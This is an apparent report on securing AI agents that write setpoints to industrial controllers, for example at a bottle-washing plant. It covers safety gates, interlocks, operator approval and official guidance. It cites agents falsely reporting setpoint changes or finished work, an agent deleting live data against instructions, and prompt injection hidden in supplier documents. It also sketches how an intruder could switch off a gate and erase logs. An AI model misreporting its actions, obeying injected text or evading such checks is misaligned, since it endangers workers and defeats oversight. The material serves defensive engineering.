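The gate that Joo and Kim used on their air-drying plant had more checks. It first checked that the setpoint was on the run's allow-list and that the value was in range. It then checked whether a person had recently written to the plant, which helps keep an agent from working against an operator. It also limited the size of each step, the change per hour and the total change, and required a wait between changes. Without the limit on total change, an agent could reach any permitted value in small steps.

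That limit also kept the agents from warming the test chamber by the full 0.6 °C the task asked for. They could change the supply-air setpoint by 3 °C in total, enough to warm the chamber by about 0.5 °C. They could still succeed because the target band began at 0.3 °C, but a slightly tighter limit could have made the task impossible.

### Permitted commands that do harm together

Suppose the gate also lets the agent start and stop the washing line's pump if the tank is more than 20 per cent full. The agent raises the setpoint to 80 °C for cleaning. An hour later, when the workers have returned to the line, it starts the pump. The gate permits both actions, and water at 80 °C reaches people who expect it at 60 °C.

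If a rule blocks the pump only while the setpoint is above 65 °C, the agent can lower the setpoint to 60 °C and start the pump while the water is still near 80 °C. The interlock needs to use the measured temperature and the state of the line, so that the pump can run only if the water is below 65 °C or the guard doors are closed and locked. Hoffman's four checks, as Help Net Security reports them, don't include a rule that combines several values.

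Taukoor and colleagues show why no filter can make such decisions from the text of a command alone. "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is safe when the machine's protective light beam is clear, but unsafe when a person's arm blocks it. A text-only filter receives the same input in both cases, so whether it always gives the same answer or guesses at random, it gets one of the two cases right on average.

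The test used 15 pairs of situations. In each pair, the same command was safe in one machine state and unsafe in the other. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both situations correctly.

| Model | Pairs correct from the command alone | With the safety rules added | With the rules and the machine's state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
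| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The three successes without the machine's state were luck, because the model gave different answers to identical prompts. When given the state, the best model still got two pairs wrong, and Llama denied nearly everything. An ordinary program that applied the rules got all 15 right, but this only confirms that the inputs were sufficient, because the same rules had defined the correct answers. The researchers wrote the test themselves, and results from four small models are weak evidence about the largest ones. Still, a plant has no good reason to use a language model to judge an interlock that a few lines of code can enforce.

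General-purpose safety filters also did badly. Llama Guard 3, a model that flags harmful text, flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands. Neither filter had access to the machine's state, so Granite Guardian 3 can't have flagged those 12 commands by checking it.

An interlock protects only against the dangerous combinations that engineers thought of in advance, and a faulty thermometer can make a rule useless. The plant's state can also change between the check and the action. If the tank is 41 per cent full when the gate approves the heater and 39 per cent full a minute later, the approval is out of date. The PLC's own level interlock handles this better because it repeats the check on every scan.

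### Harm that builds up one step at a time

A sequence of changes can do harm even when each one passes a check of the plant's whole state. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let a language model set target purities for the two products of a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each change, a gate copied the simulation, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and checked it against nine limits. If the copy broke a limit, the gate kept the last targets it had accepted.

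In some runs, the model began to treat the column's current, drifting purity as its target. The early steps looked harmless over the next 30 minutes, so the gate let them through. It blocked later steps near the limit and reduced the accumulated error in the worst runs by more than 90 per cent, but it couldn't return the column to its original target. In one case, it blocked the model's attempt to do so because the sudden change would have required an impossible flow.

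Without the gate, the drift appeared in six of ten runs, but it appeared in none after Rosenthal clarified one line of the prompt. Prompt rules are therefore worth writing well, although ten runs can't show that the drift will never return.

The gate also blocked a lot of normal operation. It stopped 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because the column's target purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. The tank's upper limit of 85 °C has the same fault. In 221 cases, the gate replaced a blocked target with an identical one. Of the 200 runs with the gate, 51 ended at the first decision because there was no earlier accepted target to fall back on. Operators who see a gate stop production for no good reason will be tempted to switch it off.

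### 480 approval requests in a shift

A person can catch a wrong setpoint that every automatic check permits. An operator who knows the line is running would refuse 80 °C. This works only if the operator reads each request, which depends on how many there are.

An agent that reviews a setpoint every five minutes, as Rosenthal's did, could make 12 approval requests an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour shift. An operator who supervises five such agents would receive 480 requests, or one a minute. Checking each properly might take 30 seconds, or half the shift in total. After a few days in which every request was harmless, many operators would approve them without reading. An attacker can exploit this approval fatigue by making a harmful request look like the other 479.

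A plant can reduce the operator's load by asking the operator only about unusual changes. If the setpoint gate handles 39 of every 40 requests alone, the operator receives 12 a shift and spends six minutes on them. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a gate of this kind for robots, which authorises a command, rejects it, or defers it when critical information is missing. The plant operator depends on the gate to select the right 12 requests, and will never see a harmful change that looks ordinary.

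The gate, rather than the agent, should write the request that the operator approves, because some of Joo and Kim's agents reported setpoint changes that they had never made. The gate can use live data to write a message such as "Setpoint from 60 to 80 °C. Line running, guard doors open." An operator can judge that in a few seconds, whereas "write 80 to register 12" may mean nothing to someone who didn't program the PLC.

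Approval also takes time. A five-minute delay is harmless for the tank, but a process that becomes dangerous in seconds needs automatic protection.

### Records the agent can't edit, and a way back

Agents' reports are a poor record of what they did. When Tripathi and colleagues asked for a comparison of two calibrations, leading models sometimes returned a complete report, with a table of results and file sizes, although the commands had never run. One cause was a gateway between the model and its tools that could drop a command without reporting it. The researchers added a program that checks whether any tool ran. If none did, the program withholds the answer and makes the model try again.

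A plant needs the same separation for setpoints. The gate can record every request and decision, and another computer can read the setpoint from the PLC once a minute and compare it with the gate's record. If the PLC holds 80 and the gate has no record of a change to 80, somebody has bypassed the gate. A Rockwell Automation specialist quoted by Food Engineering recommends looking for unexpected changes, even from accounts with valid logins, and comparing them with firewall and computer logs to tell maintenance from an attack.

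A log can help someone notice a harmful change sooner, if someone is checking it, but it doesn't prevent the first one. Comparing records won't reveal a wrong value that the gate approved. The expense is mostly staff time to review alerts.

Once staff have found the problem, they need a way to restore normal operation. For the tank, they need a trusted copy of the PLC's program, a list of normal settings, and a procedure for running without the agent. CISA and its partners advise keeping a record of the known good state and a means of returning to conventional automation or manual control. Hawkes suggests letting agents practise upgrades and rollbacks in a cloned test system.

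The plant has to test its rollback, because a backup may be out of date or fail to load. Restoring a setting also doesn't immediately restore the process. An operator can change the setpoint from 80 back to 60 °C in a second, but the water stays hot. If the heater is off and six litres of water at 15 °C flow in each minute while the same amount flows out, the tank takes about an hour to cool to 60 °C. Nobody should start the line before then.

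### When several barriers fail together

Suppose an outsider has hijacked the agent and tries to make a harmful change. In this invented example, the gate misses one such change in 100, and the monitoring system fails to alert an operator in time for one in ten. If the two failures are independent, both occur in one attempt in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.1).

Suppose the plant saves money by running the agent, the gate and the monitoring log on the same engineering workstation. An intruder who gains administrator rights there can switch off the gate and delete the log entries. If this happens in 2 per cent of attempts, the chance that both barriers fail is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 per cent. That is 21 times the earlier figure, although neither barrier is more likely to fail on its own.

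In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models suggest defences for a network gateway and an ordinary program decides which ones to activate. The system's guarantees depend on this separation, and the researchers assume that nobody can tamper directly with the deciding program. An agent with administrator rights on the computer running such a program would make that assumption unsafe.

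Separate computers help only if the agent can't reach the PLC except through the tank's gate. A firewall rule must therefore block Modbus messages from the agent's computer and allow those from the gate. Engineers could also build the range check and the pump interlock into the PLC's own program. An agent with engineering software would then find them much harder to remove if the PLC's physical key switch were set to "Run". But changing either one later would require testing and perhaps an outage.

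Barriers on separate machines can still share a cause of failure. If engineers copy the gate's upper limit from the same faulty data sheet that the agent reads, both will accept the same wrong value. If the gate uses the PLC's thermometer, a faulty reading will mislead both. The tank's safety system avoids this by using its own thermometer, but it adds no protection against scalding at 80 °C. When engineers multiply the barriers' failure probabilities, they should leave out any barrier that doesn't respond to the harm in question.

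### Is existing practice enough?

Specialists disagree about how much of this is new. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, told Food Engineering that plants following the ISA/IEC 62443 standards should have little risk from AI embedded in their systems. He argues that these plants allow only the connections they have explicitly approved, so AI can't communicate outside its zone without permission. Lee Coffey, a marketing manager at Rockwell Automation, says in the same article that AI doesn't fundamentally change how plants should manage security.

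Others want controls made for AI. Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty wants strong identity and access controls for AI models, and plug-ins checked before installation. Mike Carr of Xona Systems, which sells secure remote access, wants AI tools isolated from production equipment and a person to approve the changes those tools recommend for critical infrastructure. Hawkes tells AVEVA's customers that "guardrails won't protect you" from prompt injection. He warns especially against agents that can access private data, read untrusted content and send information out.

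Most of these people work for vendors. Rockwell sells automation equipment and has a reason to reassure buyers, while Claroty and Xona profit from concern about access. Hawkes's warning deserves somewhat more weight because he gave it in a talk about connecting language models to AVEVA's own products.

Reynolds's argument is sound for an AI feature that works inside one zone and needs no outside connection. It is weaker for an agent such as OpenClaw, because an attacker's email can reach the agent through the same approved conduit as a genuine quotation.

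Besides zones, the standards call for least privilege, meaning each user and program gets only the rights it needs. This should already rule out running an agent under an engineer's full account. Range checks, interlocks, separate safety systems and backups are also older than language models. A plant that applied these rules strictly would have most of the barriers it needs, so part of the disagreement is about whether "existing practice" means what the standards require or what plants actually do.

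The main barrier to add for agents is a check on every action. A plant can usually give a trained engineer broad rights because she knows why she is changing a setpoint and will ignore an instruction hidden in a supplier's PDF. An agent may not understand the reason for a change, and it may follow the hidden instruction. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industry, similarly holds that a correct diagnosis doesn't make the recommended action safe. It judges each proposed action on its evidence, authority, procedure and physical effect, and a good result on one can't compensate for failure on another. The framework is at an early stage and is not presented as ready for use in plants.

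The published tests can't settle the dispute because none of them tested a hijacked agent in a network built to ISA/IEC 62443. Tripathi and colleagues and Rosenthal used simulators, Taukoor and colleagues scored only written replies, and Joo and Kim ran agents on a real plant, but nobody tried to hijack them. Existing practice is probably enough for an agent that answers questions from a one-way copy of the plant's data. If the agent can write to the control system, the plant also needs a separate identity for it and a gate, running on a machine the agent can't control, that checks each command against the state of the process.

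## What do authorities ask for, and what have industrial operators done?

Chinese authorities advise industrial companies to keep OpenClaw off their control networks. The US and its allies prefer sending plant data out to AI systems and advise organisations to give agents only low-risk tasks. Almost all of this is advice. EU law will impose binding duties on some AI in critical infrastructure, but not before December 2027. The official texts don't show how many plants follow them, so they are a poor guide to what operators do.

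### Five Chinese warnings in seven weeks

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the first warning on 5 February 2026, according to VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*. The ministry had found people running OpenClaw with inadequate security settings, and StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw’s Security Risks* reports that the ministry called for better precautions.

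The national computer emergency team then issued its alert about OpenClaw's fragile default settings on 10 March. According to TechNode, it advised users to isolate the agent on the network, manage passwords and keys better, check where plug-ins come from and install patches promptly. By then, China Daily reported, the major Chinese cloud platforms were all offering one-click deployment, so users could start the agent without first reading about its settings.

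On 11 March the industry ministry's vulnerability-sharing platform, NVDB, published "six dos and six don'ts". Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) lists official updates, strict limits on internet exposure and least privilege among them. NVDB also described four typical uses of OpenClaw: office work, software development and IT maintenance, personal assistance, and financial trading. None of these is plant control, though two are close enough to it to be relevant.

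The Chinese text in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* advises companies that use OpenClaw in the office to put it in its own network segment, away from key production environments. It also advises them to forbid unapproved OpenClaw terminals and keep complete logs. For development and maintenance, NVDB advises against installing the agent directly in a production environment. It recommends running the agent in a sandbox or virtual machine without administrator rights, blocking a list of dangerous commands, and having a person approve important operations. In software, "production" means live rather than test systems, so NVDB may not have meant factories.

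The list of blocked commands would give little protection on an engineering workstation, because an agent could change the tank's setpoint with a few lines of Python. A plant that uses Python for other work can't easily block it.

The industrial notice of 12 March, which Huanqiu reprinted, is more specific about plants. The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center gives three pieces of advice:

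1. In principle, give OpenClaw no system-level permissions, which include administrator rights and the ability to run commands. If the agent really needs them, the company should first carry out a full security assessment and approval, limit the permissions strictly, and then monitor and audit the agent continuously.
2. Install OpenClaw in a separate isolation zone with no direct connection to the industrial control network. Keep its management ports off the internet, and allow remote access only through a company VPN, a zero-trust gateway or a jump host.
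3. Install the latest stable version from official channels, turn on update reminders and apply security patches. Back up data before each upgrade, and afterwards restart the service and check that the patch works. Install only signed plug-ins from trusted sources.

To follow the second point, a plant would have to remove OpenClaw from operator stations and engineering workstations, which normally sit on the control network. Agents on these machines are the Center's main concern. But the Center forbids only a direct connection, so it isn't clear whether an agent in the isolation zone could still send setpoints through a gate on another computer.

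The exception in the first point is also vague, because the Center doesn't specify who should carry out the assessment or give the approval. If the engineer who wants the agent can also approve it, the rule adds little protection.

The third point suits plants better than automatic updates would, because a reminder lets staff choose when to install a patch. However, the Center doesn't mention trying the patch on a test system first. A signature shows who published a plug-in and that nobody has altered it since, but a publisher can also sign a harmful plug-in.

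On 22 March the emergency team and the Cyber Security Association of China issued longer guidelines for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). The guidelines recommend that ordinary users install OpenClaw on dedicated devices or virtual machines (Newsgd, 2026, *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers*).

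These warnings came during a rush to adopt the software. MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) describes growing use by individuals, companies and local governments, and attributes the March warnings to technical units affiliated with the central authorities. The government also wants more AI in industry, so Chinese plant managers have official reasons both to install agents and to keep them away from the machines. A client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), reports that three state bodies, including the industry ministry, issued a policy on 8 May that sets safety principles for agents and promotes their adoption. China's "AI Plus" programme aims for 90 per cent AI integration in key industries by 2030.

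### The allies' principles for AI in plants

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance with four principles: understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The guidance covers predictive models as well as language models and agents.

In the second principle, the agencies advise owners to consider whether established technology would meet their needs before choosing AI. They give a fictional example of a company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, the company defines success as 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. It also sets safety and security conditions, such as rare false alarms and data collection that uses no more than 80 per cent of the network's capacity. If the bottle-washing plant did the same,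 it might find that a timer could warm the tank before each shift as well as an agent could.

Much of the guidance concerns suppliers, because some control equipment now comes with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. The agencies advise buyers to negotiate contracts in which the supplier:

- explains which AI features the product contains and where their models run
- reports any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
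- agrees to limits on the use of the plant's data, including for training
- lets the operator switch AI features on and off.

Buyers should also ask whether the product can work on site without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud.

An AI system should pass tests on purpose-built test equipment, and then on more realistic equipment outside production, before operators use it on a running process. Operators should also decide in advance how poorly it must perform for them to return to conventional automation.

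The agencies advise plants to limit active control by AI "without a human in the loop", and to add points where a person can intervene if AI changes control logic. They don't forbid AI from controlling equipment, so an agent with write access to the tank's controls could be acceptable under the December principles if people kept enough control over it.

### Zero trust, without a word on agents

In April 2026, five US agencies published CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). Under zero trust, being inside the network is not enough to give a user or program access. The plant checks identity, context and risk for each request, and plans as though an intruder has already got in. The agencies warn that applying office-style zero trust wholesale to plants is neither reasonable nor feasible, because an access check that fails at the wrong moment could endanger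 people. They insist on emergency access for operators.

The guide doesn't discuss AI agents, but its rules for people and ordinary software would cover much of what an agent does. It recommends setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller. For the tank, an agent's account could read every register but write only to register 12. With an old PLC, the plant would need a gateway to enforce this.

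The guide also has the clearest procedure for approving changes. Specialists review each proposed change for engineering, safety, physical limits, operations and maintenance, and a manager then authorises it. Staff back up the full system immediately before and after the change. An operator's routine setpoint change wouldn't normally go through this review, but a decision to let an agent change setpoints arguably should, because it alters who controls the tank.

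### "Careful adoption" and its five kinds of risk

According to Crowell & Moring, the May 2026 guidance by ASD's ACSC and five other agencies is the first from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) specifically on agents. It covers agents in IT systems generally and refers plant operators to the December principles for governance. Its five risk categories apply readily to the bottle-washing plant.

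| Risk category | What can go wrong | Possible example at the plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | The agent has more rights than its job requires | An agent that only needs to read temperatures can also change the PLC's program |
| Design and configuration | The system checks a permission once and relies on it afterwards | A contractor loses his access at noon, but the agent still obeys him because it checked at start-up |
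| Behaviour | The agent reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted | An agent with orders to avoid stoppages turns off security updates that need a restart |
| Structural | An error spreads through connected agents and tools | One agent invents a heater fault, and another lowers the setpoint because of it |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct what caused an action | Three agents contribute to a setpoint change and leave records in three different places |

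The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They recommend starting small and giving an agent more freedom only as the organisation learns how it behaves. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all, since removing it may be safer than automating it.

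The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reading last night's temperatures would be low-risk by this test, but changing the tank's setpoint probably wouldn't be, because it could scald someone and that injury can't be reversed. Taken literally, the advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks would keep them from writing to most equipment that can hurt someone. The agencies also write, without giving figures, that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and support mission-critical work. If that is right, some organisations already use agents for more than low-risk tasks.

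Some recommended measures have weak experimental support. One is to have a second agent check new tasks against policy, but adding a second model brought little or no benefit in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulations. Another is to give the agent explicit "do-not-do" rules. Crowell & Moring describe a technology company whose agent deleted live data in spring 2026 despite instructions not to run destructive commands. The agencies also ask for constraints that the agent can't override, and a separate checking program like the one tested at Argonne would qualify.

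Australia has since repeated parts of the advice. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentioned live monitoring, alerts, logs of actions and their outcomes, and a way to stop an agent. In August, after the waiting-list incident, its Australian Cyber Security Centre again urged individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

### Singapore's advice on OpenClaw itself

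The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (28 May 2026) has the most practical instructions for OpenClaw users. It draws on a case study by IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator. The agency advises organisations to avoid the open-source form of OpenClaw in "mission-critical environments" and on systems that handle sensitive data. It mentions variants such as NanoClaw and Nvidia's NemoClaw but leaves organisations to check whether these are secure enough.

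If an organisation does run OpenClaw, the agency prefers several agents with narrow jobs to one with broad access. Each agent should have its own short-lived credentials, and its outgoing connections should pass through a proxy that enforces the organisation's rules. A person should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the system should enforce that approval requirement instead of relying on instructions in the prompt.

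The agency also advises moving OpenClaw's logs, which by default go to a temporary directory that many computers empty when they restart. If the bottle-washing plant's staff restarted a workstation because the agent was misbehaving, they might erase the record of what it had done.

Before deployment, staff should make requests that the safeguards ought to stop. At the tank, an engineer could ask the agent for 95 °C and check that the gate refuses, then ask for 80 °C and check that an approval request reaches the operator. The agency advises rebuilding the agent from a known good copy after a break-in and including its persistent memory in the recovery, because a restart alone could leave an attacker's false note about the normal temperature in place.

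### Where the authorities agree and differ

| Document | May an agent touch the control network? | Who approves write access? | What should the plant log? | Who is accountable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese industrial notice, March 2026 | No direct connection | Approval needed for system-level permissions; approver not specified | Continuous monitoring and auditing of the agent | Not specified |
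| Allied principles for AI in OT, December 2025 | Preferably not; data should flow out | Operators and engineers take part in critical decisions | AI inputs, outputs and times, under a separate AI identity | People, for safety; each party's role agreed in advance |
| US zero-trust guide, April 2026 | No rule for agents; remote users enter through a jump host | Specialist reviewers, then a manager | All privileged sessions, with the logs stored outside the plant network | The system's defined owner |
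| Allied guidance on agents, May 2026 | No broad access to critical systems | Designers or operators decide which actions need a person's approval | All agent operations and changes of privilege | Whoever the organisation's policy names |
| Singapore's OpenClaw advisory, May 2026 | Avoid open-source OpenClaw in mission-critical environments | A person, for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Every action, traceable to its source | Not specified |

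All five would allow an agent outside the control network to read a copy of the tank's data and suggest a setpoint for an engineer to type in. They differ more on whether an agent may write setpoints through a gate. The Chinese notice forbids a direct link but doesn't mention a gate. The December principles would allow the arrangement with human oversight, while the low-risk rule of May probably wouldn't. In Singapore, it would depend on whether a bottle-washing line counts as mission-critical, a term the advisory doesn't define.

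Only the zero-trust guide sets out a sequence of reviewers for approving an agent's actions. The May guidance adds a useful rule that the agent must not decide when it needs permission. An agent that could classify its own actions might label a jump to 80 °C as routine.

The authorities all ask for records, but they differ on what to record and where to send it. The May guidance asks for the most, including prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning and decisions. It acknowledges that such logs become large and repetitive, which makes useful information hard to find. A plant should treat the logged reasoning with caution, because an agent's account of its own actions can be false. The zero-trust guide asks for less detail but is stricter about where the records go. It says the plant should send session logs out of its network, with no control path back in.

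Accountability gets the least practical detail. The December guidance states that people are ultimately responsible for safety, so a company can't blame the software, but it doesn't identify which people. It advises owners to define roles with the AI maker, the equipment supplier and the integrator. If the plant's energy-saving service can use a cloud calculation to change a setpoint, the contract should specify which company checks that path and which one pays if it fails.

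### Which rules bind

The December principles are explicitly voluntary. The April and May documents are also guidance, and Singapore's agency describes its measures as best practices. The Chinese notice uses stronger language, such as "strictly forbidden", but under the heading of recommendations. It also refers companies to two existing Chinese documents that may impose separate duties, one on protecting industrial control systems and one on classifying and managing industrial internet security.

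Advice can become binding through contracts. According to Crowell & Moring, the US defence department plans mandatory security requirements for the AI it buys. Congress wants the department to base them on existing documents as far as possible, so the May guidance could influence them. A clause proposed for other federal contracts would require AI suppliers to keep logs for at least 90 days after an incident involving government data. Manufacturers that don't sell to the federal government would be unaffected.

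Crowell & Moring write that the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires transparency, technical safeguards and human oversight for high-risk systems. They include highly autonomous agents in that class, but the Act as adopted in 2024 classifies systems mainly by their intended use. One high-risk use is as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that only searches manuals at a water utility wouldn't qualify.

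An agent that adjusts pumps or pressures is a less clear case. The 2024 text counts a component as a safety component if it performs a safety function, or if its failure endangers people or property. A utility could argue that its agent only saves energy and that separate equipment performs the safety function, but a regulator could reply that a wrong pressure might burst a main.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as pressure equipment. The bottle-washing plant doesn't supply water to the public, so its tank agent wouldn't fall under the critical infrastructure category.

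### What operators and suppliers have done

Official guidance records what authorities want, and its limited evidence about what operators do is mostly about older technology. In the zero-trust guide, CISA and its partners write that operators frequently use time-limited access to confine remote suppliers to agreed maintenance periods, and that physical presence is a common second check alongside a password. A plant could apply both controls to an agent, for example by giving it an account that works only on Tuesday afternoons while an engineer is at the equipment. The guide gives no names or figures, and it doesn't show that anyone has done this with an agent.

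BP is the only plant operator named as a contributor to the December principles. The other named contributors sell networking or security products, and unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations also took part. BP's involvement shows that at least one large operator has considered the subject, but not what BP permits in its own refineries.

Warnings have spread quickly. WaterISAC's *CISA Guidance* (2026) shared the zero-trust guide with the US water sector the day after publication. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) repeated the Chinese emergency team's alert within a week and named energy among the sectors at risk. Both organisations distribute advice, so their notices are not evidence that any utility changed anything.

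Suppliers' proposals need the same care, including the Siemens researchers' idea of requiring an engineer's approval after simulation and AVEVA's cloned test system. A proposal in a research paper or talk doesn't establish how a product works by default, so a buyer would have to check the installed software.

| Measure | Who is behind it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No direct link between OpenClaw and the control network | Chinese industrial security centre | Recommended |
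| An engineer's approval after simulation | Siemens and university researchers | Recommended |
| A product that defends against autonomous AI attackers | Booz Allen | Announced |
| Time-limited access for remote suppliers | Plant operators, according to CISA | Described as frequent, without figures; not specific to agents |
| A separate program that checks an agent's commands on real equipment | Joo and Kim, at a Korean test plant | In use during the experiment; it refused 25 of 61 commands |

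The evidence from the Korean plant is the strongest because the researchers published what the checking program did, including the commands it blocked. But the plant was a research facility, and its staff had no production targets to meet. A factory whose checking program blocked that many commands would come under pressure to loosen the limits.

Surveys suggest that many companies aren't ready to follow the official advice. About a quarter of the SANS respondents didn't know whether their AI could send commands to the plant, which they would need to know to approve write access properly. Crowell & Moring cite a figure from the research firm Gartner that only 13 per cent of organisations believe they govern their agents adequately. That figure covers organisations in general and measures confidence, so it can't show how many plants have an approval rule or whether those rules work.

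Companies also have reasons to keep good rules private. A utility that announced which computers run agents and who approves their commands would help an intruder choose a target, so the lack of a public statement is weak evidence that a company has no safeguards. An announced ban is also weak evidence that no agents are running, because engineers can install them without asking, and a ban doesn't remove agents already installed.
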